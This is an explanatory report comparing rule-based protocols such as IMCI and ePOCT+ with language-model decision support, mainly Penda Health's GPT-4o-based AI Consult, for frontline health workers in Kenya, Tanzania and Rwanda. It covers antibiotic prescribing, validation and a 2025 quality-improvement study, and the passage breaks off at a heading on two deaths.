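# Rule-based protocols and open-ended language models as clinical support for frontline health workers

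## Frontline care and the two kinds of decision support

In countries with few physicians, nurses, clinical officers and community health workers (together called health workers here) give most frontline care. Clinical decision support is software that gives a health worker advice about a particular patient during the visit. Two kinds are now available in these countries. With a protocol, the health worker answers fixed questions and the software applies rules that clinicians wrote in advance. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is trained on large amounts of text and generates a new answer to each input.

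### Health workers and their decisions

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 per 1,000 in the mostly wealthy countries of the OECD. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) uses these figures to explain why clinical officers provide so much of Kenya's primary care. Kenyan clinical officers hold a three-year diploma in clinical medicine and may diagnose and prescribe independently. Tanzania had only 0.05 doctors per 1,000 people in 2018, and *Digital Clinical Support Tools to Improve Child Health* (Tan, 2024) describes the health workers who fill the gap. Enrolled nurses and clinical assistants train for two years after secondary school and clinical officers for three, compared with five for medical doctors. Village health workers, who see patients at home or at a community post,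 have no formal health training.

The mix of health workers differs a good deal between countries. Clarke-Deelder, Amor Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Know-do gaps in the clinical management of childhood illness*, studied the people who treat small children in three countries. Nurses made up 87% of the sample in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, while community health workers made up 76% in Nigeria. Tan cites evidence that health workers with shorter training who take over physicians' tasks, in areas such as HIV care and child health, often match physicians' outcomes. But they tend to work in a hurry, with little supervision, few diagnostic tests and no senior colleague to ask. The median visit in the Nairobi-area clinics that Agweyu and colleagues studied lasted 11 minutes. Brey, Gitau and colleagues (2026), in *Equity by design in artificial intelligence for primary care*, write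 that a rural nurse might see more than 70 patients a day. Over an eight-hour day, that leaves less than seven minutes for each.

In a consultation, a health worker makes four decisions that are easy to confuse: triage (how urgent the case is), diagnosis (what the illness is), treatment (what to give for it) and referral (whether the patient should go on to a hospital or a larger clinic). One decision can be right even when another is wrong or unsettled. A health worker can rightly send a convulsing child to hospital without knowing whether the cause is malaria or meningitis. A missed diagnosis can also end in the right drug. *Primary Care Case Management of Febrile Children* found that clinicians in Dar es Salaam seemed to miss pneumonia and ear infections in feverish children, yet most of those children got antibiotics anyway, for some other diagnosis. A tool may therefore improve one decision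 without affecting the next, so a single "accuracy" score is a poor guide to its worth.

### IMCI on paper

Health workers used charts long before they had tablets. The World Health Organization (WHO) and UNICEF introduced the Integrated Management of Childhood Illness (IMCI) in the 1990s to reduce deaths among children under five, and more than 100 countries have since adopted it. Its designers wrote it for health workers who are not physicians. Each chart lists, from left to right, the signs to look for, the class of illness they indicate, and the treatment for that class.

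The Bhutan Ministry of Health's *Integrated Management of Neonatal and Childhood Illness (IMNCI) Chart Booklet* (2025) is a recent national edition. For a child between two months and five years, the health worker first checks for general danger signs: being unable to drink or breastfeed, vomiting everything, convulsions, and being lethargic or unconscious. If the child has any of these signs, the health worker classifies the illness as "very severe disease", gives a first injection of two antibiotics, and refers the child urgently. The chart does not require the health worker to name the disease.

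If the child has a cough, the health worker counts breaths for a full minute, looks for the lower chest drawing inward, listens for noisy breathing, and measures blood oxygen saturation. A saturation under 90% means urgent referral. Fast breathing or an indrawn chest means pneumonia and five days of oral amoxicillin. Breathing is fast at 50 breaths a minute or more before the first birthday and at 40 or more after it. An 11-month-old who coughs, breathes 44 times a minute and has none of the other signs has a cough or cold, and the mother goes home with advice on soothing the throat and on when to return, but no antibiotic. Two months later, the same child breathing at the same rate would have pneumonia and would get amoxicillin.

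Much therefore depends on whether health workers carry out assessments such as counting breaths, and often they don't. Kulinkina, Rwandarwacu and colleagues (2026) report in *Effectiveness of a digital clinical decision support algorithm for guiding antibiotic prescribing* that health workers on average carry out only half of the recommended assessments. In *A cluster randomized trial assessing the effect of a digital health algorithm*, a Tanzanian study, health workers in usual-care clinics assessed on average 26.3% of the major IMCI symptoms and signs. *Impact of digital clinical decision support on quality of care*, a study in Somalia, found that no child in its sample got a complete check for danger signs before a digital protocol was introduced.

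Part of the explanation is that many health workers do not know the guideline. In the study by Clarke-Deelder and colleagues, only 18% of Congolese providers and 40% of Nigerian providers had ever attended IMCI training. In a Nigerian survey, *Knowledge of pulse oximetry, indications for oxygen therapy*, 80% of respondents wrongly named fever as a general danger sign, and doctors did hardly better than the rest.

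Lack of knowledge explains less than half of the failures to treat correctly, though. Clarke-Deelder and colleagues gave providers imaginary cases and then watched the same people at work. On the imaginary cases, 77% recommended fluids for dehydration, but in real visits only 51% of children with that diagnosis got them. For malaria the figures were 87% and 76%, and for pneumonia they barely differed. Across countries and illnesses, lack of knowledge accounted for between none and 40% of the failures. The data are old (2013 to 2015), and the Congolese interviewers read out a list of possible treatments, which probably made providers seem more knowledgeable than they were. Still, the finding fits the other causes that Kulinkina and colleagues and Tan list: too few staff, mental overload, low motivation, poor pay and missing equipment.

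Software that only supplies knowledge does not address those causes. A tool that requires each step might do more, but it cannot ensure that health workers perform the step properly. In *Identifying clinical skill gaps of healthcare workers*, Karoui, Rwandarwacu and colleagues (2025) observed 188 visits at Rwandan health centres where staff already had a protocol on a tablet. Health workers skipped the breathing rate in 43% of cases and the oxygen reading in 33%, partly because they thought these signs unimportant when the queue was long. The researchers had picked the ten centres with the most unusual data, so an average centre would presumably perform better.

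### Why children with viral illness get antibiotics

Antibiotics kill bacteria but have no effect on viruses. In the Dar es Salaam cohort, 68% of the diagnoses were probably viral, mostly colds and stomach infections. Yet Kulinkina and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 60% of children's outpatient visits in sub-Saharan Africa end with an antibiotic. The two figures come from different places, so one cannot be subtracted from the other, but they leave little doubt that antibiotic overprescription, giving antibiotics to patients whose illness does not call for them, is common.

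Part of the problem is that viral and bacterial illnesses look alike. Tan cites an analysis of a very large set of childhood pneumonia cases in which symptoms and signs poorly predicted chest X-ray findings. Because fast breathing does not distinguish viral from bacterial infection, a health worker who follows the IMCI chart exactly will still give amoxicillin to some children with viral infections.

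The rest has to do with what happens to a health worker who guesses wrong. In *Principles, practices and knowledge of clinicians when assessing febrile children*, Kenyan clinicians described pressure from families, understaffing, and the fear that a child would get worse before coming back. A Tanzanian clinical officer quoted in *Tanzanian primary healthcare workers' experiences of antibiotic prescription* (Emgård, Mwangi and colleagues, 2021) was similarly unwilling to withhold treatment, saying, "I cannot send home a child who comes to me with high fever." This is understandable, because a child with a bacterial infection who goes home untreated may die, and everyone will know who saw them last, while a child with a virus who goes home with amoxicillin recovers and people credit the drug.

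Prescribing antibiotics can harm people other than the patient, because each course kills susceptible bacteria and leaves more room for resistant ones, which then multiply and spread. *Healthcare workers' perspectives on antibiotic utilization in children under five* (Manegabe, Mwangi and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that resistant bacteria directly caused 1.27 million deaths in 2019 and contributed to nearly 5 million. Most of the health workers Emgård and colleagues interviewed saw resistance as a problem for the individual patient who misuses the pills, so they hardly considered the harm to others when prescribing. Better prescribing alone will not solve the problem, since poor sanitation and unclean water also spread resistant bacteria.

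Prescribing fewer antibiotics is not always better, either. In Clarke-Deelder and colleagues' sample, providers diagnosed 55 Nigerian children with pneumonia or another serious chest infection, but only 40% of them got an antibiotic. Overuse and underuse occur together, sometimes in the same clinic, so a tool that only lowered the total number of prescriptions could do so by withholding antibiotics from children who need them.

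Two cheap devices can reduce the uncertainty, and each helps with a different decision. A CRP test measures C-reactive protein in a drop of blood from the finger. The liver releases this protein during inflammation, and levels tend to rise higher in bacterial infections than in viral ones, so the result helps health workers decide whether to give an antibiotic. A pulse oximeter is a clip that shines light through a finger or toe to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries. A low reading means the child is dangerously ill, whatever the germ, so it helps with triage and referral. Rwandan health centres do not normally offer either test to children.

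The CRP test on its own has had somewhat disappointing results. Tan reports that pooled trials show it probably reduces prescribing without harming recovery, but that in the largest trials many health workers did not use the test or did not act on the result, and prescribing fell only a little. Several of those trials also gave no guidance on which patients to test. When most patients tested have little chance of a bacterial infection, a larger share of the high readings are false alarms. Tan suggests building the test into a digital protocol that picks out the patients who need it.

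### Protocols, language models and hybrid designs

The health worker enters answers into the protocol, such as the child's age, symptoms, breath count and CRP result. The software applies rules that clinicians derived from guidelines such as IMCI, then proposes a diagnosis with a treatment or a referral, which the health worker can accept or reject. Every possible proposal is written in advance. The tool's design guarantees that identical answers always produce identical advice. This guarantee covers only the rules, and Karoui and colleagues stress that a wrong answer typed into the tablet may still yield a wrong diagnosis and a wrong treatment.

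A language model takes ordinary text as input. In the Kenyan trial by Agweyu and colleagues, which ran from April to July 2025 and used OpenAI's GPT-4o, the input was everything the clinical officer had entered in the patient's electronic record, including free-text notes, except the patient's identity. The model repeatedly computes which fragment of text is likely to come next and adds it, based on its training, its developers' instructions, the record and the text generated so far, rather than consulting a list of medical rules. The result is open-ended advice, such as a comment on the diagnosis or a warning about a drug, in words that nobody approved beforehand. A second run on the same record can produce different wording and occasionally different advice.

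A hybrid design uses a language model for some steps and fixed rules for the others. For example, the model might turn a nurse's notes into answers to a protocol's questions, and the protocol's rules would then determine the treatment.

### Where advocates differ

Antibiotic prescribing is the easiest difference to measure between the two kinds of support. A protocol can make the prescription depend on a breath count or a CRP result, so its builders expect fewer unnecessary antibiotics. A language model comments on whatever the health worker has recorded, and its builders hope this will improve reasoning across the whole visit, including the decision to prescribe. It is reasonable to doubt that such comments can change a habit so strongly driven by fear and custom.

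Language models, however, cover a wider range of patients. IMCI covers only children under five, and health workers have long complained to researchers that digital protocols cover too few illnesses and ages. Of the patients in the Kenyan trial, about 23% were under five and more than 60% were adults. A protocol for young children would not have applied to most of them, while a language model will respond about any patient. Agweyu and colleagues caution that these models were trained mostly on text about high-income health systems and may fit local diseases and resources badly.

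The disagreement about harm is partly about which kind of mistake is worse. A faulty rule gives the same bad advice for every patient who meets its conditions. A language model may give good advice about one patient and then state something false about the next in the same confident tone. People who favour protocols doubt that a tired health worker will notice the error. People who favour language models reply that health workers make mistakes too, and that a second opinion that is sometimes wrong may still prevent more harm than it causes.

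Validation, which means showing that a tool does what it should, safely, for its intended patients, also differs between the two kinds of support. Reviewers can in principle check a protocol's rules one by one, though this does not prove that patients do better. Nobody can list everything a language model might write, so evaluators have to test a sample of its answers, which may not be representative. The models also change. Newer ones have since replaced GPT-4o, and Agweyu and colleagues call their own results "a temporal benchmark rather than a fixed estimate of capability".

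The last dispute is over auditability, the ability to find out afterwards why a tool gave a recommendation and to reproduce it. An investigator can trace a protocol's advice to a rule and an answer, whereas a language model's input and output can be kept but no written rule connects them. Brey and colleagues argue that health workers need outputs that someone can trace, review and correct, because they remain accountable for the patient. They favour hybrid designs over excluding language models from the clinic, because they think a conversational front end can make the tool easier to use while guideline-based logic behind it preserves accountability.

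## The case for rule-based protocols

Supporters of protocols point out that in ordinary visits, health workers skip much of the examination and give an antibiotic when they are unsure. A protocol addresses the first problem by requiring the health worker to enter the signs before the tablet shows a diagnosis, and the second by setting a written threshold for when a cough calls for amoxicillin. Tan cites a Tanzanian study in which health workers checked all ten essential signs and symptoms in 71% of children when they used a protocol, compared with 21% when they used paper charts. People can also read, debate and approve the rules before any health worker applies them to a child.

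### One child, step by step

A health worker might see a two-year-old girl who weighs 12 kg and has had a cough and fever for four days, and count 38 breaths in a minute. The health worker's clinic uses ePOCT+, a protocol for sick children that researchers have introduced in Tanzania, Rwanda, Kenya, Senegal and India. The rules below come from the Rwandan edition, and *ePOCT+ Rwanda* (von Kalckreuth, Rwandarwacu and colleagues, 2025) presents them as flow charts.

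If the girl were unconscious or convulsing, the health worker would press an emergency button and go straight to instructions for immediate treatment. She is neither, so the health worker enters her age, weight, temperature and upper-arm circumference (a measure of malnutrition) and checks for danger signs. These are much the same as on the IMCI chart, and they also lead to an antibiotic injection and referral to hospital. If a child seems unable to drink, the health worker offers water and checks whether it stays down. This girl has no danger signs. She has a fever, so the health worker also gives her a rapid malaria test, which is negative.

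The next rules check for severe pneumonia. Any one of four findings is enough: blood oxygen under 90%, grunting, breathing so difficult that the health worker thinks the child needs referral, or a chest that draws in combined with a breathing rate at or above the 97th percentile (faster than about 97% of comparable children). The girl's oxygen is 96%, and she has none of the other findings.

At 38 breaths a minute, the girl is below the IMCI threshold of 40 for her age, which WHO's *Manual for the Health Care of Children in Humanitarian Emergencies* (2008) also gives. By that rule, she has a cough or cold and goes home without an antibiotic. ePOCT+ instead counts breathing as fast from the 75th percentile up to the 96th. Small children and feverish children breathe faster anyway, and the tool's predecessor, e-POCT, set the percentile by both age and temperature. Since 38 breaths may be fast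 for some two-year-olds but not others, both branches of the protocol are worth following.

If her breathing is not fast and her chest does not draw in, the tablet shows "cough or cold", and she gets no antibiotic or referral. If her breathing is fast, she needs a CRP test. The test strip shows one of four ranges: under 10 mg per litre, 10 to 40, 40 to 80, or 80 and above. A result under 40 means viral pneumonia, which needs no antibiotic. A result of 40 or more means bacterial pneumonia, which the family can treat at home with an antibiotic.

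When the clinic has run out of CRP tests, the rules fall back on the IMCI threshold of 40 breaths a minute and again classify the girl's illness as a cold. She could therefore get amoxicillin only in a clinic that has the test. Supporters can fairly answer that the test has found an infection the breath count missed. But this means the CRP branch leads to more antibiotics for some children as well as fewer for others.

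Suppose her result falls between 40 and 80. The software calculates the dose from her weight and prompts for the drugs and forms the clinic has in stock. WHO's *Pneumonia Policy Brief* (2014) recommends two amoxicillin tablets twice a day for five days for a child who weighs at least 10 kg but less than 14 kg. If each tablet contains 250 mg, a common strength for children, she takes 1,000 mg a day, or about 83 mg per kilogram of body weight. The health worker can then accept, change or reject the diagnosis and treatment.

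### From ALMANACH to ePOCT+

These thresholds are the result of about a decade of redesign. Rambaud-Althaus, Shao and colleagues (2015) describe the first tool in the series, ALMANACH, which ran on smartphones in Tanzania, in *Managing the Sick Child in the Era of Declining Malaria Transmission*. They compared each IMCI rule with the medical literature and with a study of what caused fever in 1,005 Tanzanian children. They doubled the number of general danger signs from five to ten, adding signs such as stiff neck and jaundice. Health workers using IMCI were meant to complete the assessment of a child with a danger sign, but ALMANACH moved them directly to emergency treatment and referral because finishing the examination takes time.

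For feverish children over one year old, ALMANACH raised the breathing-rate threshold for pneumonia from 40 to 50 breaths per minute and required a second count. A threshold of 40 detects a few more true cases, but Rambaud-Althaus and colleagues judged that it also flags too many children who do not have pneumonia.

Their other main change was for children with a fever, a negative malaria test and no visible cause. The 2008 edition of IMCI had no classification for these children, and health workers who feared a urinary infection or typhoid tended to give antibiotics. ALMANACH added a urine test for children under two and an examination of the belly for older ones. If these found nothing, the screen showed "likely viral infection". This gave the health worker a diagnosis to tell the mother, which presumably made it easier to send the child home without antibiotics. *New Algorithm for Managing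 Childhood Illness Using Mobile Technology (ALMANACH)* reports a trial in which 15% of children managed with the tool got an antibiotic, against 84% under standard practice.

e-POCT came next, and its designers added tests to the signs. Keitel, Samaka and colleagues (2019), in *Safety and Efficacy of C-reactive Protein–guided Antibiotic Use*, set out its rule for a child with cough and fever but no severe signs. Breathing at or above the 75th percentile, or a chest that drew in, qualified the child for a CRP test, and a result of 80 or more led to amoxicillin. Children with malaria but no severe signs got no antibiotic, because malaria itself raises CRP and only one of the 1,005 children in the earlier fever study had both malaria and pneumonia on an X-ray.

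The reason for testing in two steps is Bayes' theorem, the rule for how far a finding should shift a probability. In *ePOCT+ and the medAL-suite*, Tan, Cobuccio and colleagues (2023) explain that few children without severe signs need antibiotics, so a sign must be strongly predictive to justify giving them. With invented numbers, suppose 5 in 100 coughing children need an antibiotic, or odds of 1 to 19. A sign twice as common in those children as in the rest raises the odds to 2 to 19, or about 10%, so if every child with the sign were treated, about nine in ten courses would be unnecessary. If the child then has a positive test, and positive results are five times as common in children who need an antibiotic, the odds become 10 to 19, or 34% (provided the sign and the test are independent). Tan and colleagues accept a lower CRP threshold for a child with another serious illness, who starts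 with higher odds.

ePOCT+ kept this reasoning and, in answer to health workers' complaints about narrow scope, widened the range of patients. The Rwandan edition covers ages from one day to 14 years, with 57 diagnoses for infants under two months and 144 for older children. The designers also removed or left out signs that health workers could not assess reliably. One was capillary refill, the time skin takes to regain its colour after pressure, even though it predicts severe illness well.

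For a feverish two-year-old with a cough, no severe signs and a chest that does not draw in, the successive rules compare as follows.

| Rules | Breathing counts as fast | CRP needed for an antibiotic |
|---|---|---|
| IMCI | 40 a minute or more | No test |
| ALMANACH | 50 a minute, counted twice | No test |
| e-POCT | 75th percentile or above | 80 mg per litre or more |
| ePOCT+ (Rwanda) | 75th to 96th percentile | 40 mg per litre or more |

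### How clinicians write the rules

Experts usually write a guideline as prose, someone turns the prose into a decision tree, and a programmer turns the tree into code for a tablet. Somebody can misread the guideline at each handover. For instance, "Give antibiotics if the child looks unwell" has to become a question with fixed answers, each leading to a next step.

Tan and colleagues built the medAL software to remove one of these handovers. In medAL-creator, a clinician with no programming skills drags questions, conditions and diagnoses into a tree and attaches drugs to each diagnosis. A second program, medAL-reader, runs that same tree on the health worker's tablet. When somebody edits the rules, automated tests check that the older parts still give the expected results. The team also checked the dose of every drug by hand for different ages and weights.

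Health authorities control which rules reach clinics. Under *The Tools for Integrated Management of Childhood Illness (TIMCI) study protocol*, the team programs rules that the health ministry has approved, then tests them on written cases and with health workers before roll-out. According to the website for the medAL-suite software, administrators then assign each health facility a version of the rules.

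The software also collects data from every visit, and machine-learning models use those data to look for improvements, according to the Dynamic Project's website (2024). The tool still follows fixed rules, because the models only propose changes. Under the procedure that Tan and colleagues describe, review panels have to approve any change in clinical content before it goes into the tool.

### Five guarantees

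Five guarantees follow from this design, provided the software works as its designers intended:

1. Within one version of the rules, the same complete set of answers always produces the same proposal.
2. The tool can display only diagnoses, treatments and referrals that people approved in advance.
3. Every proposal traces to a written rule and to the answers that met its conditions.
4. When an answer falls outside the limits written into the rules, the tool proposes referral or stops without proposing a treatment.
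5. The rules stay as they are until someone issues a new version.

Rule-based protocols offer only limited guarantees. Two health workers who examine the same girl may count 39 and 41 breaths per minute, and so reach different diagnoses under the IMCI threshold. Prior approval covers what appears on the screen but not the medicine the child takes, since the health worker can reject the proposal or add a diagnosis.

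The guarantee about scope is the most limited. A rule can exclude a fifteen-year-old, because the protocol asks for age, and it can send a child with a large, lasting neck swelling to hospital. But no rule can detect an illness that nobody thought to list. A child whose cough comes from a rare disease may meet all the conditions for a common cold, in which case the tablet will show that diagnosis.

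Tracing also has a practical problem. Von Kalckreuth and colleagues warn that their printed charts can differ from the program, which the team went on adjusting during and after the study. The chart for sore throats contradicts itself. A score of 3 or more means a bacterial infection and an antibiotic, while a score of 3 or less means a viral infection and no antibiotic, so a child who scores exactly 3 fits both rules. This is probably a drawing error, and a reader can find it in a minute, which is a point in favour of written rules. But an investigator who wanted to know what a tablet had displayed on a given day would need the version of the program that the clinic was using.

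More importantly, a tool can provide all five guarantees and still be wrong about the patient. ALMANACH, e-POCT and ePOCT+ all provide them, yet they contradict one another. For a two-year-old whose breathing is fast by the percentile rule and whose CRP is between 40 and 80, e-POCT recommends no antibiotic and ePOCT+ recommends one. Each gives the same answer every time, from an approved list, by a rule that anyone can look up, but they cannot both be right about the same child.

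The evidence also doesn't settle whether a CRP threshold of 40 or 80 is better. In the e-POCT trial, 393 children without malaria qualified for a CRP test. Ten had a result of 80 or more and another 16 fell between 40 and 80, so the lower threshold would have raised the number classified as having bacterial pneumonia from 10 to 26. None of those 16 met the trial's criteria for treatment failure, which slightly favours the higher threshold, but with so few children the true failure rate could still be nearly one in five. Keitel and colleagues also report two children with a CRP under 40 who were in hospital with severe breathing trouble a day later. It is not known whether an antibiotic would have helped them, and children managed with e-POCT did better overall than those managed with ALMANACH.

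The evidence for the older rules is no stronger. Rambaud-Althaus and colleagues found very few studies behind the IMCI signs for referral. The signs identified only 46% of the children who needed hospital care in a Kenyan study, compared with 86% in Bangladesh. The designers still kept all the signs because missing a gravely ill child seemed worse than referring too many children. That choice is reasonable, but it remains a judgement rather than a research finding, even when it is built into software.

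Supporters can make the narrower but still valuable claim that a wrong rule doesn't change from one use to the next, so once someone finds it, the designers can correct it for every clinic at once.

### Objections from the clinic

Some critics find the logic too rigid, since a rule covers only what its writers thought to include. Tan and colleagues largely agree, and warn that health workers who follow the tool blindly may overlook obvious signs in the child. They therefore wrote clinical judgement into the rules. Health workers judge, for example, whether a feverish child looks well or unwell, and whether the child has "severe difficult breathing needing referral". The screen also highlights answers that lead to referral, because in early tests clinicians chose signs without realising that a severe diagnosis would follow, and then disagreed with the diagnosis.

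This makes the tool less rigid. Identical answers still give identical advice, but that means less the more the outcome depends on an impression, and a health worker who can see where an answer leads may choose it for that reason. The freedom to reject a proposal lets a nurse correct a bad rule, but also lets her give an antibiotic the tool did not recommend. Designers can at least learn from these decisions. *Clinical acceptance of a digital health clinical decision support algorithm for children* lists the diagnoses that health workers in Tanzania and Rwanda most often rejected or added.

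Data entry is a harder problem. In early tests, clinicians who had skipped the weight, temperature or breath count could not continue. Requiring a value would have encouraged them to invent one. Tan and colleagues decided to let health workers estimate some measurements, with an on-screen warning that this is second best, and to use the record of estimates to see who needs coaching. This was probably the least bad option. But a health worker cannot tell 38 breaths a minute from 41 by glancing at a child's chest, and in a clinic without CRP tests, the decision to give an antibiotic depends on that difference.

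A protocol also has to fit with the records a clinic already keeps. Some staff in the Tanzanian trial had to enter the same visit in ePOCT+, an electronic medical record and a paper log, and Tan thinks this may partly explain why they managed nearly a quarter of the children without the tool. The designers have since built a web version that can run inside a medical record system. Connecting the protocol to existing records will take more than software, since by one estimate Tanzania has over 160 separate digital health systems.

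The protocol was also poorly suited to emergencies. During one test visit, someone carried in a convulsing child. The clinician put the tablet aside, treated the child from memory, and gave the wrong class of antibiotic at the wrong dose. The designers added an emergency button after that visit. Other visits showed that clinics often lacked the recommended drug, so the designers added alternatives for most conditions.

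Equipment failures were a smaller obstacle than one might expect. Unisanté's *Dynamic electronic decision trees to manage sick children in Tanzania* reports computer problems on 7.3% of clinic days where health workers used ePOCT+ and on 4.1% in the comparison clinics, with power cuts on 6.1% of days in both. The designers use a small local server to let a clinic's tablets share patient records without an internet connection. Tan and colleagues concede that their software does not solve low motivation or poor pay.

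## The case for open-ended language models

In 2019 and 2020, Penda Health, which runs 16 low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, built decision trees into its electronic medical record to remind clinical officers of the guidelines for some common conditions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year, helped by other quality programmes. But the trees covered few conditions, and officers still took incomplete histories and missed diagnoses. When ChatGPT appeared, Penda's chief medical officer, Robert Korom, thought a language model could cover many more conditions and kinds of error, according to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025).

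Supporters of language models generalise from experiences like this one. The model works from notes the officer types anyway, so nobody has to answer a fixed list of questions. It can respond to any complaint in a patient of any age, and it costs a few cents a visit. Agweyu and colleagues think that rigidity and heavy data entry have limited what rule-based tools achieve. PATH, a non-profit that helps develop and test health tools, argues more broadly in its *Global Learning Agenda on Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) that language models could bring good advice to places with few staff.

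### Version 1: a button with four prompts

Penda introduced its tool, AI Consult, in February 2024. A clinical officer who wanted advice clicked a button in the patient's record and chose a prompt, the written instructions sent to the model with the patient's data. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) describes four prompts. Officers could use the "comprehensive consult" to request several paragraphs on possible diagnoses, tests, treatment and gaps in the history, usually with a teaching point. They found those answers too long, so Penda wrote a "summarised consult" to request one paragraph of practical steps. Officers used the "management plan" to request only treatment advice for a diagnosis they had already entered. In September 2024, Penda added "How's my documentation?", which officers could use to request a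 rating of their notes.

Whichever prompt the officer chose, the model received the full record of the visit so far, without the patient's identity. This could include age and sex, vital signs, free-text notes, chronic illnesses, pregnancy history, test results, diagnosis and drug orders. Penda did not train the model further or connect it to a library of guidelines, so local knowledge had to go into the prompts. The team found that putting too much in them made the answers less accurate.

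Between February and the start of October 2024, the share of visits in which officers used the tool rose from 4% to 47%. They preferred the summarised consult, which made up 61% of uses. Many of their complaints concerned local details. The model sometimes suggested drugs that Kenyan pharmacies do not stock, or classed Zefcolin, a local cough syrup, as an antibiotic. Penda's quality team checked 100 random cases and judged none of the answers unsafe. A later review of 1,469 records, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), did find harmful advice. That review identifies the model as GPT-4o, while Obong'o and colleagues call it GPT-4.

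The button was a larger problem because some officers clicked it only when a case seemed complex. The tool therefore could not help an officer who was confident but wrong.

### Version 2: a check that runs in the background

In January 2025 Penda made the tool run automatically, so officers no longer had to ask for its advice. Whenever an officer finishes one of five parts of the record (the complaint with vital signs, the notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the drugs) and moves on, the software sends the record so far to the model and receives an answer in under three seconds on average. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell marks a response that the officer can open or ignore. A red response opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, though the officer can still leave the plan unchanged.

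Each call to the model starts a new conversation with two parts. The first is Penda's instructions, which differ for each of the five stages. They tell the model that it is supporting clinical officers in Nairobi, define the three colours, give worked examples, and require exactly one colour with a reason and a suggested action. At the treatment stage, red is for serious problems such as antibiotics for a confirmed viral illness, a wrong dose, or a severely dehydrated child with no plan for fluids. Yellow is for smaller problems, such as a cough syrup of doubtful value. The instructions also give fluid volumes for dehydrated children and the preferred drugs for urinary infections in Kenya. Penda dealt with the earlier mistake by adding that Zefcolin is a cough syrup.

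The patient's data follow. By the treatment stage these are age, sex, pregnancy status, vital signs, complaint, notes, test results, diagnosis, drugs and referrals.

Agweyu and colleagues used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o in the Kenyan trial, with a temperature of 0.1. Temperature controls how often a model picks a less likely next fragment of text. Near zero, it almost always picks the most likely one, so two runs on the same record usually give similar results. They set top-p to 1.0, so it excluded no fragments, and limited answers to 1,024 fragments, or several hundred words. The quality-improvement study earlier that year used the August 2024 release of GPT-4o.

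Suppose the officer treating the two-year-old girl from the ePOCT+ example is instead using a language model with Penda's instructions, and enters her cough but no breathing rate. One passage of the instructions makes that a yellow alert, and another makes it red. The printed ePOCT+ charts contain a similar conflict, but a programmer has to resolve such conflicts before a protocol can run. A language model can run without anyone resolving them, and it may give a different alert for the next child. If the officer does record 38 breaths a minute and diagnoses pneumonia, whether the model flags the diagnosis depends on its training, because the instructions refer to the IMCI guidelines but give no breathing threshold.

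In one of several real cases that Korom and colleagues print, a 17-month-old had watery diarrhoea with no blood or parasites in the stool. The officer prescribed rehydration salts, zinc and metronidazole, an antibiotic that also kills some parasites, then removed the metronidazole after a red alert that nothing in the record called for it. Penda's instructions never mention this drug, so the case is a fair example of what supporters hope for from free text.

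Another case is weaker evidence for language models than it looks. A vomiting child of two and a half had a low haemoglobin, but the officer diagnosed only bacterial tonsillitis, adding iron-deficiency anaemia after a red alert. A simple rule could have caught the omission, since Penda's instructions explicitly require a red alert when anaemia is missing from the diagnoses. The alert also did not flag the tonsillitis diagnosis, even though the child had no fever, no pus on the throat and a negative test for strep, the usual bacterial cause.

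### The 2025 quality-improvement study

Penda randomly assigned the clinical officers in each of 15 clinics to work with or without version 2. The study ran from 30 January to 18 April 2025, with 57 officers who had the tool and 49 who did not. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, although the two groups in their table add up to 39,579. OpenAI's web page lists 20,859 visits with the tool where the paper has 20,589, so someone probably swapped two digits, an error that does not affect the results.

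A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, reviewed the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits for errors. The physicians did not know which officers had the tool, or that the study was about AI. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. From March onwards, officers with the tool made 32% fewer errors in history-taking, 10% fewer in choosing tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment.

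These are relative reductions. The paper also reports that the tool prevented about one treatment error in every 14 visits and one diagnostic error in every 18. Together, these figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to just under 50%. That is a substantial improvement across a whole clinic network, but the physicians still found fault with the treatment in nearly half of the visits where the tool was running.

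Physicians who scored the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error, so what counted as an error depended partly on who scored it. Agreement was only 0.22 for treatment and 0.23 for diagnosis, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Since the physicians did not know who had the tool, their disagreement should hide a real difference more than it creates a false one.

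A more serious concern is that the physicians judged only the written record. The tool prompts officers for missing details, and those who had it wrote longer notes, about 600 characters by the end, compared with 490 for those without it. Some of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may therefore come from better notes about the same care. Better notes explain less of the improvement in treatment, because the physicians also found fewer wrong drugs among the prescriptions.

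Coaching also mattered a lot. In February, when officers had the tool and some initial training, treatment errors were only 4% lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues as champions in each clinic, coached officers one to one, and told them how they ranked against their peers in acting on red alerts. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%, while it stayed near 40% among officers who could not see the alerts. The 13% reduction therefore reflects both the software and the management campaign, and a clinic that only buys the software should expect a smaller one.

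Visits also took longer with the tool, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. Officers did not have to fill in any new fields, but one complained that the tool "requires adequate documentation", and those who used to write their notes after the patient left had to write them during the visit. The claim that language models need no extra data entry is therefore only partly true. Most officers seem to have thought the tool was worth the extra time and effort. All 36 who had the tool and answered a survey said it improved their care, although another 21 did not answer.

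OpenAI supplied the model, paid for the study, advised on the tool's development, selected the 108 physicians, and took part in the analysis and writing. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI and ten at Penda, so nearly all of them had a stake in a good result. The physicians did not know the group assignments, which guards against bias, and the researchers published their analysis code. They could not publish the patient records for privacy reasons.

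Patients reported similar outcomes with and without the tool. When Penda phoned them eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose officer had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not respond.

### Two deaths

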